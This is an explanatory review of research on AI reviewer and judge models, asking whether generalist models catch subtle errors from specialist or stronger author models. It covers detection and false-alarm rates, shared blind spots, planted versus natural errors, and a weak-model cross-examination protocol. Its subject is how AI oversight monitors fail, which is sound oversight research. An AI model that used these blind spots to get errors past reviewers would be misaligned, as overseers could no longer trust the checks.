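# Can generalist reviewer models catch subtle errors from domain-specialist models?

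## What it means for a reviewer to know less than the author

People who build and use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often have one model check another's work. The author model produces an answer, a proof, a piece of code or some other output. The reviewer model, also called a judge, verifier, critic or grader in papers, accepts or rejects it. The practice has spread because models write far more than people have time to read. Its weakness, also found in auditing and peer review, is that the author may know the subject better than the reviewer. The expertise gap is this difference, judged by how well each model does the task itself. Here, a specialist is a model that is better in one field because of its training, tools, source material or greater ability there. A generalist is a model without special training, tools or source material for the field.

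In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) gave HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small model tuned for medicine, reports of rare cases with the name of the diagnosis removed. One patient was a five-day-old boy who had been vomiting without bile since birth and had passed no stool. His first X-ray showed a single bubble of air, in the stomach, and a later one showed two. HuatuoGPT worked through the findings in order and called the correct diagnosis, a blockage at the stomach's outlet (pyloric atresia), plausible. It then settled, with some confidence, on a blockage in the duodenum, the first stretch of the small intestine. Human experts scored this answer 0.00, but automated judges gave it full marks, 1.00, even though they had the correct diagnosis as a reference answer.

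One clue to the mistake is that the answer first places the blockage above the point where bile enters the gut, but ends by placing it in the third portion of the duodenum, which is below that point. A reader has to know the anatomy to see the conflict, because the text otherwise looks like a careful clinician's work. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, made the same wrong diagnosis from the same report. Without a reference answer, a generalist reviewer that solved the case itself might well have made this mistake too and taken the specialist's agreement as confirmation.

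### Three kinds of expertise gap

HuatuoGPT is a specialist by training, and most people probably picture a specialist author as one with extra training on the field's material that the reviewer lacks. This difference in training is a less dependable sign of greater expertise than the label suggests. In Ajmal M. and colleagues' study, experts scored the generalist GPT-4o-mini higher overall than HuatuoGPT, 0.867 against 0.699, though GPT-4o-mini also had a more elaborate prompt. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a benchmark of scientific reasoning, four science-specialised models averaged 25.0% and 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%. The two groups contain quite different models, so these averages do not isolate the effect of specialist training, but they suggest that a model's name is not enough to infer an expertise gap.

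Comparing a tuned model with its base model is a cleaner test, but the results are mixed. In *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, medical versions beat their base models on most datasets. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), the medically tuned UltraMedical understood medical jargon worse than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about it. *MedMeta* (2026) tested models on writing the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier studies. Automated judges rated the medical model MedGemma above the general model Gemma when both worked from memory, but neither experts nor automated judges found a significant difference once both had retrieved source material. If that pattern is general, a good part of the advantage from tuning is better recall, and a generalist reviewer could make up some of it by looking things up.

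Most experiments instead test an ability gap, in which the author is the stronger model overall. The design comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argue for answers and used weaker models as judges. Earlier experiments had mostly created the gap by hiding a text from the judge. Kenton and colleagues objected that future systems will also differ from their supervisors in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, so experiments should include those differences. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also tested an ability gap, choosing their models by benchmark rankings. Claude Opus 4.5 argued, and the judges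 ranged from GPT-5.2 down to the small Llama-3.1-8B. They concede that benchmark rankings are a limited measure of the gap, but prefer them because they reflect broad capability, including the ability to persuade.

That breadth makes the results harder to apply to a generalist reviewing a specialist. A weak reviewer of a strong author lacks knowledge of the field, reasons less well, and may be easier to persuade. A leading general-purpose model checking a narrow medical model may lack only the knowledge. Ability-gap experiments could therefore understate what such a reviewer can do, though by how much is hard to guess.

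In an information gap, the author has tools or source material that the reviewer lacks. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example involving an assistant that retrieves passages and answers from them. Someone wanted to know what building an extra storey onto a home typically costs, and the assistant replied that the passages did not settle the question. A reviewer model that saw only this reply found no error in any of three runs, which is understandable because a cautious system should decline to guess. The same reviewer rejected the reply when it also saw the three retrieved passages, because one of them stated a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

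Greater ability helps a reviewer little when it lacks the source needed to check an answer. Kumar and colleagues compared three reviewers whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On a benchmark of claims paired with source documents, the best reviewer without the source did worse than the worst reviewer with it. Without the source, a reviewer can use general knowledge but cannot check an answer against the relevant passage. Where the source exists, a small part of it may be enough. In another of their tests, giving the reviewer only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the errors found with all of it.

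### Subtle errors and planted errors

An error is subtle when it leaves the output fluent and consistent, so that finding it takes field knowledge or careful reasoning. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, illustrate this with a made-up but realistic database question about how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. A model writes a query that counts the rows whose location column names the state, and gets 2. The right answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and the state now appears only in the prefix of each site's identifier. The query runs, uses a real column and correctly counts the rows that match, but it doesn't account for this change, which the people who maintain the data know about.

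If an error counts as subtle because reviewers miss it, then a finding that reviewers miss subtle errors is true by definition. Some experiments come close to this. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and asked them to confirm that a reviewer model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This was a sensible way to produce hard training examples, which was largely the purpose, but a low detection rate on these bugs would partly reflect the selection rule.

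Reviewers also miss errors that are not subtle. The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) describes how Med-Gemini, a medical model, reported an old infarct (tissue killed by a blocked blood supply) in a patient's "basilar ganglia". No such structure exists; the term combines the basal ganglia and the basilar artery. The research paper presenting the finding had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication. None of them caught the error, but a neurologist outside the company did. Google calls it a misspelling. Anyone who had looked the term up would have seen the problem, so the miss probably has more to do with attention than expertise.

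Experimenters can test a reviewer by planting errors in correct work or by collecting errors that models made on their own. With a planted error, they know exactly what is wrong and where, and can show the reviewer the same text with and without it. But planted errors may not resemble real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark of automated peer review, used a language model to write contradictions into research papers, which can leave unnatural wording that a reviewer might notice. Every review system in the study did worse on real mistakes than on the planted ones.

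Planted errors can be harder to spot than natural ones. In McAleese and colleagues' study, people had more trouble spotting the bugs that contractors inserted than the natural bugs, because the test set included only natural bugs that a human rater had already caught. Any collection of natural errors that depends on people noticing them will leave out the ones people overlook. There seem to be many of these, since OpenAI's critic model found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless.

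One way around this is to use questions with an answer key. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had models solve mathematics and multiple-choice problems, marked the solutions against known answers, and then asked reviewer models to judge them without seeing the key. The errors are natural, and no person has to spot them. But the method works only in fields where answer keys exist, and it marks a solution with faulty reasoning as correct if the final answer is right.

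### Checking compared with solving

The main reason to expect a less knowledgeable reviewer to be useful is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. The usual example is factoring. Someone looking for the prime factors of 8,633 by hand can try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, but won't succeed until the twenty-fourth prime, 89. Checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication and a quick check that both numbers are prime. As the numbers grow, the work of searching grows far faster than the work of multiplying. Zhou and colleagues mention a similar case in convex optimisation, a branch of mathematics concerned with finding best values, where a solution can come with a certificate that makes it easy to confirm that nothing better exists. In both cases, the reviewer needs only enough skill to understand the evidence that comes with the answer.

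Many answers come without such evidence. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) roughly distinguishes two kinds of false claim. The first is easy to catch because it breaks a rule of arithmetic or syntax, contradicts a cited source, fails a formal specification or conflicts with a well-indexed fact. The second takes essentially the same expertise to refute as to avoid. "Duodenal atresia" is of the second kind, because nothing in the phrase shows whether it is right, and testing it means working through the diagnosis again. In Zhou and colleagues' case studies, reviewer models tended to work this way, producing their own solution and comparing it with the author's. A reviewer that does this loses the benefit of checking being easier than solving, and it is likely to misjudge the answer wherever its own solution is wrong. The errors of stronger authors are also harder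 to catch.

Adding more reviewers helps only up to a point, which Gutiérrez works out. Let *a* be the share of outputs that are wrong, and *c* the share of those wrong outputs that lie in a blind spot common to all the reviewers. Let *d* be the probability that at least one reviewer flags a wrong output outside the blind spot, and *r* the probability that a flagged error then gets repaired or thrown out. If repairs introduce no new errors, the share of outputs still wrong after review is

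*a* × [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *rd*)]

With enough independent reviewers, *d* approaches 1, but even with perfect repair the expression can't fall below *a* × *c*. If 5% of outputs are wrong and 40% of those errors lie in the shared blind spot, 2% of outputs stay wrong however many similar reviewers check them. The 40% is invented for this example, and the real figure has to come from experiments. The boy's case, where a generalist and a specialist made the same mistake, is the kind of error that would count towards it. Gutiérrez recommends shrinking the blind spot by bringing in something new, such as fresh evidence, tools, human experts or formal checks.

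### Measuring a reviewer

Two rates describe a reviewer's performance. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs it rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. Neither has a standard name in the literature. Zhou and colleagues call the detection rate the "true negative rate", while other papers call it recall. Zhou and colleagues also count a rejected correct output as a false negative, while Gutiérrez counts it as a false positive.

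Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer that rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of correct outputs accepted. Guessing, accepting everything, and rejecting everything all score 50%. On this measure, Kumar and colleagues' three reviewers scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source material, barely better than chance, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it.

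Balanced accuracy is designed to ignore how common errors are, but in practice their frequency matters a great deal. A reviewer that accepts 95% of correct outputs and rejects 30% of wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 62.5%. If it reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are correct, it catches 15 of the 50 errors but also rejects about 48 correct outputs, so only 24% of its flags are right. The table compares this with the same reviewer's results on a test where half the outputs are wrong, as is common in experiments.

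| 1,000 outputs, same reviewer | 5% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 15 of 50 | 150 of 500 |
| Correct outputs rejected | about 48 of 950 | 25 of 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 24% | 86% |
| Share correct before review | 95% | 50% |
| Share correct among accepted outputs | 96.3% | 57.6% |

The reviewer is the same in both columns. Its flags look trustworthy on the balanced test, but on a good specialist's work three in four are mistaken, and the accepted outputs are only slightly better than the unreviewed ones (96.3% correct against 95%). Simple accuracy would also mislead, because the reviewer gives the right verdict on about 92% of the 1,000 mostly correct outputs, while accepting everything unread would be right 95% of the time.

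Venkat and Anjali found an improvement of about this size in practice, on a set of database questions. Their author model was right 92.6% of the time. Of the answers their revised system passed without a warning, 95.7% were right, but the system also withheld 8.8% of the correct answers. It relied mainly on whether repeated attempts at a question agreed, and less on a reviewer model, but the same arithmetic applies to any filter.

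Whether a reviewer like the one in the table is worth having depends on what happens to the outputs it flags. Discarding them all throws away three good answers for every bad one. If a human expert checks them instead, the expert reads about four outputs for every error found, against 20 when picking outputs at random. The expert never sees the 35 errors that the reviewer accepted.

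## Reviewers of different strength tested across several fields

The number of errors a reviewer misses depends on both the reviewer and the model that wrote the answers. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models review answers from all 15, including their own. Fourteen were open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The questions comprised 2,347 mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to olympiad level; 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions on 14 subjects; and 901 problems that mostly test reasoning from a short text. All the models are general-purpose, so the experiment tests a gap in ability rather than specialization.

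Zhou and colleagues first had each model answer every question 64 times. They measured a model's ability by its share of correct answers, and a question's difficulty by the average share across all 15 models. The reviewers then judged eight answers from each author model to each question, four right and four wrong where the model had produced enough of each. To compare how often reviewers detected different author models' errors, Zhou and colleagues used only questions that every author model had got wrong at least once, because weak models also fail on easy questions that strong ones rarely get wrong, which could distort the comparison.

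### Errors that hold together

In all three areas, nearly every reviewer caught a smaller share of the wrong answers as the author models got stronger. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest of the open reviewers, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a newer model that solves more of the hard problems than Qwen2.5-72B does. Most reviewers accepted more than 70% of the correct answers from every author model, and close to all of those from the strongest. But even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy would be only 58.5%.

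One problem in the set illustrates the difference. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the question is how likely their sum is to be even. The sum is even if both pick 2 (probability 1/36) or if neither does (25/36), so the answer is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, including that a 2 and an odd prime make an odd sum, but then added up all of them and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B spotted the contradiction, rejected the answer and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o wrongly claimed that both numbers must be odd, which leaves out the pair of 2s, and reasoned consistently from there to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer and repeated the false claim in its explanation, although it had solved the problem correctly when reviewing Llama's answer.

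Zhou and colleagues think weak author models typically contradict themselves, while strong ones carry one early mistake through coherently. They tested this by having GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes and missing final answers, and it found fewer of these in stronger models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini may have overlooked faults in well-written answers for the same reason the reviewers did, which would exaggerate the trend. Still, the explanation fits the detection rates.

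A specialist's errors could be even harder to catch. Any reviewer can test the claim about the number 2 by trying it, but a generalist may not be able to test a claim about anatomy or case law.

### Correct answers to hard questions

As questions got harder, the reviewers rejected a larger share of correct answers, but their detection rates showed no consistent trend. A large part of the cause seems to be that they solve the question themselves and compare results. In one hard problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags then match. Two of the six balls Bob chooses from have the colour that Alice moved, and returning either one works, so the answer is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, got this right. GPT-4o counted only the case where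 Bob returns the very ball Alice moved, calculated a probability of 1/5 (even on that reading it would be 1/6), and rejected the small model's answer.

GPT-4o made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of its wrongful rejections on hard questions, so such mistakes can't explain most of these rejections.

On the hardest reasoning problems, some reviewers did worse than chance. This can happen when reviewers solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and there are few options. Suppose a reviewer always gets a three-option question wrong. It rejects every correct answer, because none matches its own. It accepts a wrong answer whenever the author model picked the same wrong option, which happens half the time if their choices are unrelated. Its detection rate is 50%, its false-alarm rate is 100%, and its balanced accuracy is 25%. If both models lean towards the same wrong option, it does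 even worse.

### What a stronger reviewer adds

Averaged over all questions, reviewers' balanced accuracy rose almost in line with their own ability to solve the questions. Most of that relationship comes from questions of medium difficulty. On questions that the models got right 40% to 50% of the time, the correlation was above 0.9. A stronger reviewer can solve many of these questions that a weaker one can't, so it more often has a correct solution to compare against.

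On hard mathematics problems, with success rates of 20% to 30%, being better at solving them made little difference to how well a model reviewed solutions. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of these problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both reached a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a reviewer has to solve well over 60% of such problems before its verdicts improve. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracies still differed by about 10 percentage points. Being able to solve a problem is evidently not enough to catch someone else's mistake in it, as the example of the primes also suggests.

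Paying for a more expensive reviewer may make the least difference where help is most needed. Zhou and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as filters that discard the answers they reject. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy and very hard problems, and when a strong model had written the answers. With strong models' answers, neither filter raised the share of correct answers by more than about 10 percentage points. GPT-4o was much more useful with weaker models' answers. On one set of 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

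The main patterns held across several changes of set-up. Zhou and colleagues tried a 235-billion-parameter model, instructions to solve the problem before judging, and two reviewers that write out long chains of reasoning. Unlike the others, the reasoning models caught more errors as questions got easier, but errors from stronger models were still harder for them to catch.

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, provide a partial check on these results. They had small models answer each mathematics problem four times. When the answers differed, a reviewer judged them, and a fixed rule either picked one or kept the majority answer. When the reviewer was gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model from OpenAI, accuracy rose above a majority vote by 5.0 points on school word problems, 5.9 on competition problems and 3.5 on questions from an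 Indian engineering entrance exam. When the small models reviewed their own answers under the same instructions, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points.

Their explanation rests on how much evidence an acceptance provides. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by

(1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − detection rate)

which is how many times more often the reviewer accepts a correct answer than a wrong one. On the word problems that Agrawal and colleagues used for development, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, or odds of 3.5 to 1. An answer with a single vote was right 9.7% of the time, or odds of about 1 to 9. To justify choosing the single vote over the three, the ratio has to exceed 32. The small models reviewing themselves managed 1.6, and gpt-oss-120b managed 47.5.

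In Zhou and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-72B had a detection rate of 17% on Qwen3-32B's answers, so by the same formula its ratio can't exceed 1/0.83, or about 1.2. If an author is right 90% of the time, acceptance by such a reviewer raises the chance that an answer is right to just under 92% at most.

Agrawal and colleagues also found more false alarms on harder questions. The detection rate of gpt-oss-120b stayed at about 95% or higher on all three sets, but its false-alarm rate rose from 13% on the word problems to 39% on the competition problems and 75% on the entrance exam. Some of these false alarms came from the review format, which made the reviewer quote and check every condition a solution relied on. When the reviewer could reason freely instead, the gains over voting grew to 5.6, 9.6 and 12.7 points.

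*Verification Beats Voting* confirms that the reviewer's strength matters, but it offers little evidence about reviewers that know less than the author model. The successful reviewer was far stronger than the author models, and Agrawal and colleagues did not test how detection changes as the author models improve. They also can't tell whether size, model family or reasoning training made the difference. Finally, they did not measure how well gpt-oss-120b would have answered the questions itself, which is the obvious alternative for anyone with access to a stronger model.

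### Flaws that experts marked

An experimenter can use an answer key to see that an answer is wrong, but not where it went wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects long solutions in which experts marked the errors. The method of creating the flaws varied by field, which affects what the scores mean.

The errors in the medical exam answers are natural ones that the model made itself. Recchia and colleagues chose questions so that a version of GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong, and clinicians then spent a median of 29 minutes per question explaining what was wrong with the model's answer. For graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts, most with doctorates, rewrote the majority of the drafts to make the errors more likely to fool non-experts. GPT-4 also planted errors in experts' solutions to problems that apply theorems, mostly in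 mathematics and related fields, and the researchers checked and revised the results. For coding, GPT-4 inserted bugs into working programs, and the researchers kept the bugs it then failed to find.

In law, surgery and Lojban, older GPT models argued for both answers to two-option questions, and experts marked each sentence of the arguments as sound or flawed. Lojban is a constructed language with a grammar strict enough for a program to check, and the task was to pick the grammatical sentence from two. One of the Lojban experts had chaired the committee that defines the language.

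The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate, both in per cent, for three general-purpose reviewers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the author models were older than the reviewers and no more capable, so the scores measure how generalists handle errors in specialist subjects when there is little expertise gap between author and reviewer.

| Field | Source of the flaws | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini | Human expert |
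|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | 48 / 2 | 79 / 5 | 78 / 0 | 44 / 8 |
| Science | Planted, most rewritten by experts | 75 / 34 | 92 / 42 | 96 / 45 | – |
| Mathematics and related fields | Planted by GPT-4 | 82 / 29 | 95 / 32 | 99 / 23 | – |
| Coding | Planted bugs that GPT-4 missed | 58 / 18 | 93 / 19 | 98 / 3 | 98 / 1 |
| Law (by sentence) | Arguments for both sides | 56 / 4 | 86 / 8 | 48 / 8 | 82 / 4 |
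| Surgery (by sentence) | Arguments for both sides | 77 / 5 | 83 / 11 | 85 / 6 | 90 / 9 |
| Lojban (by sentence) | Arguments for both sides | 75 / 17 | 92 / 30 | 90 / 33 | 87 / 1 |

The reviewers caught more of the planted errors in science than of GPT-4's own mistakes in medicine, but they also rejected between a third and nearly half of the correct science solutions. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, caught 85% of the planted errors in mathematics but only 24% of the natural ones in medicine. The source of the errors can't explain the whole gap, because the fields also differ in other ways. But the medical questions were ones that GPT-4 had failed, and a reviewer with similar training may well fail them in the same way.

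The low false-alarm rates in medicine probably make the reviewers look better than they are. The correct medical answers came from GPT-4, so they cover only questions that a model could solve. In science, experts supplied a correct solution to every question, including those the reviewers couldn't solve. If reviewers check a solution by solving the question themselves and comparing answers, as Zhou and colleagues found, they would probably reject many correct solutions to the questions they couldn't solve.

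A reviewer can also correctly reject an answer without identifying what is wrong with it. Recchia and colleagues had a Claude model compare each reviewer's explanation with the expert's. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 24% of the flawed medical answers but identified the expert's error in only 5% of them. GPT-4o rejected 75% of the flawed science solutions and located the first error in 41%. This hardly matters when the reviewer is used only as a filter, but a person who acts on its explanation could change something that was already correct.

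Experts had their clearest advantage in Lojban, where they rejected far fewer correct sentences than the models did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini each rejected at least 90% of the flawed sentences, compared with 87% for the expert who served as the human benchmark. But the models also rejected about three in ten correct sentences, while the expert rejected about one in a hundred. The expert judged only 181 sentences, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap in false alarms is large. A generalist that has seen little of a language may mistake valid sentences for invalid ones because both are unfamiliar. Reviewers could have the same problem in other obscure fields, since specialists are used partly to produce unusual but correct work.

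Newer models have closed most of this gap. The 2026 edition of *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, adds OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and only o3 matched the Lojban expert. The best model scored 0.903 against the expert's 0.921 on F1, a measure that here rewards accepting correct sentences without letting flawed ones through. Both scored 87% on naming the error in a flawed sentence. In surgery, the best model scored about the same as a majority vote of three clinicians (0.936 against 0.940).

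On the medical exam set, the best model named the marked error in 80% of flawed answers, compared with 34% for a single clinician. The clinicians' score is a weak benchmark because the questions came from US exams, most of the clinicians were based in the UK, and they often disagreed with one another. The gap does not mean that the model knows more medicine than a good panel of clinicians would.

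In science, the best model found the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. When o3 could also see the correct solution, it agreed with the experts about the first error in 79%, so some room for improvement remained. Scores were lowest on explanations of code that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. The best model found the marked fault in 40% of these, and a second human programmer found it in 26%. A correct conclusion seems to make both people and models less critical of the argument for it, although the programmers may also have disagreed about what counted as a fault. Tests that mark every step, such as the Hard2Verify benchmark for advanced mathematics, are better suited to errors of this kind than tests that mark only the final answer.

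### Shared blind spots

Different models often make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. When two models on one leaderboard both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If models picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would agree 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models also made more similar errors.

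Suppose a reviewer gets half of the author model's missed questions wrong too, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It would then accept 30% of the author model's errors because it agrees with them, before counting any it accepts because the writing is fluent.

The usual remedy is to choose a reviewer from another model family, because different training should produce different mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 models on nine sets of questions, ranging from Sudoku to graduate science. They measured the gain from review as the share of correct answers among those the reviewer accepted, minus the answering model's share before review. Gains were smallest when models reviewed their own answers, somewhat larger when they reviewed answers from other models in their family, and largest when they reviewed answers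 from another family. Gains also shrank as the reviewer's own answers became more similar to the answering model's.

More capable models accepted more of the wrong answers from their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain less from reviewing their own answers because they already check their work while answering. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The remaining errors would then be those that the model's own checking missed.

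It's unclear how much of the advantage comes from model family itself. For a strong reviewer such as Qwen3, many of the authors from other families are weaker models. Zhou and colleagues' results imply that weaker models' errors are easier to catch. The measure also gives weak authors more room to improve, since an author that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points. The same uncertainty affects Zhou and colleagues' 17% detection rate, which comes from one Qwen model reviewing another, so some of the fall from 68% may reflect family resemblance. Detection also fell by similar amounts for reviewers from other families, which suggests that author strength accounts for much of the fall.

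Song compared newer models on 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session without the original request, together found 42.7% of the 150 errors. One review by Claude and one by a model from another company together found 56.7%. Reviews by different models also overlapped less. Of the errors that at least one of two reviews found, both found 52.2% when the same model did both reviews, and between 37% and 46% when the models differed.

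The mixed pair may have found extra errors because of the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, rather than its independence, since the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from Google, did no better than Claude reviewing itself, so using a different family doesn't help much if the reviewer is weak. The errors were also planted in work by a general-purpose model, with no specialist involved. Even so, two reviews by recent models missed more than 40% of them. Song's scoring counted an error as found only if the location and keywords matched, so it may have missed some valid findings.

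Switching to another company's model or a more capable one may not remove the shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of automated judge at marking work against a list of criteria. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, and using each company's more capable model did not change this. When the other judge was confidently wrong, the language models repeated nearly all of its errors, even at higher reasoning settings. Some of these errors may be disagreements about how to apply the criteria, since human markers also differed from one another.

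Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that looking for contradictions does not solve this, because models that share a consistent error produce no contradictions. Agrawal and colleagues found a similar problem with repeated answers from a single model. To save money, their method used the reviewer only when the author model's four answers differed. On the engineering entrance exam, 46.2% of the answers that skipped review were wrong.

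## A weaker model cross-examining a stronger one on science questions

A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to question one that can. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tested this on expert-level multiple-choice questions, mostly in science. Its design comes from interactive proofs, a part of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. The main author model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed it. Both are general-purpose models, so the experiment tests a gap in ability rather than specialization. The size of that gap is uncertain because Haiku did not answer the questions by itself.

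An exchange runs as follows:

1. The author picks an option. It writes one sentence on why the option is right, three to five sub-claims that a reader could check separately, and a short paragraph of reasoning.
2. The reviewer reads this, but not the author's private reasoning, and then accepts, rejects or challenges. A challenge is a question about the one sub-claim that looks weakest.
3. After a challenge, the author defends that sub-claim and may change its answer. The reviewer then chooses again.
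4. The exchange ends when the reviewer accepts or rejects. Twelve reviewer turns without a decision count as a rejection.

An answer counts as high-confidence only if the reviewer accepts it and the author never changed it. The system withholds all other answers, including those the reviewer accepted after a change, because a change suggests that the author was unsure. A typical exchange takes about three model calls.

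One question was how to design a molecular kit that quickly detects a retrovirus during an outbreak. Sonnet chose to sequence the virus's cDNA, a DNA copy of its RNA, and then develop a real-time PCR test, which detects a virus by copying its genetic material. One of its sub-claims was that the RNA must be converted to cDNA before sequencing. Haiku objected that modern machines can sequence RNA directly. Sonnet conceded this but replied that cDNA is the standard, validated route for clinical kits. Haiku accepted the reply, and Sonnet's answer to the question was correct.

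Haiku needed some field knowledge to raise this objection, but it could not check the reply, which rested on a claim about clinical practice. A false claim of that kind could have sounded just as convincing. "Without revision" also applies only to the chosen option, so Sonnet's answer still counted as high-confidence after it weakened "must" to "is standard".

### How much an acceptance was worth

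Sedoc and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option, graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that non-experts find hard even with web search. They also used 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder collection. When Haiku reviewed Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, accepted answers were right 84.2% of the time and the rest were right 52.2% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, accepted answers were right only 15.2% of the time, 7.1 percentage points less often than the rest.

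The table adds the other main pairs and another run of Sonnet with Haiku. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures, counting every withheld answer as a rejection and using the author's final answer.

| Author, reviewer | Questions | Accepted | Right among accepted | Right among withheld | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | 48% | 16% |
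| Same pair, further run | GPQA Diamond | 55% | 93.5% | 51.1% | 86% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | 95% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | 73% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% | 67% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% | 61% | 32% |

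Haiku's strictness in reviewing Sonnet's answers was surprisingly different between the two GPQA runs. Haiku let through about half of the wrong answers in one run and about one in seven in the other, where it also rejected twice as large a share of the right answers. One run is evidently not enough to tell how strict such a reviewer will be.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's accepted answers were right 97.3% of the time, but a person rechecking its withheld answers would find an error in fewer than one in ten. Replacing the reviewer, Flash-Lite, with the stronger GPT-5.5-pro widened the accuracy gap between accepted and withheld answers from 6.6 to 17.3 points. That version also allowed up to six attempts per question and used about 29 calls instead of four, so the improvement may not come from the reviewer's ability alone.

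### Errors of reasoning and errors of knowledge

Sedoc and colleagues explain these results by the kind of error the stronger model makes. A chemistry derivation may fail because of a wrong sign or a wrong ratio of reactants. A reviewer that asks how each step follows from the last can find such an error without knowing the answer. But if the stronger model reasons correctly from a false premise, every step follows, and the reviewer has to know enough to doubt the premise.

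They cite GPT-5.4-mini's results by field as evidence. In chemistry, accepted answers were right 46.2 percentage points more often than withheld ones, but in physics only 9.9 points more often. They suggest that chemistry errors tend to be broken derivations, while physics errors involve subtler intuitions that a reviewer needs knowledge to question. The published percentages imply the counts below. The Haiku rows come from a version whose stricter instructions told the reviewer to challenge by default.

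| Author, reviewer | Field | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | Chemistry | 36 of 36 | 42 of 57 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | Physics | 3 of 4 | 23 of 82 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Chemistry | 21 of 30 | 26 of 63 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Physics | 3 of 6 | 12 of 80 |

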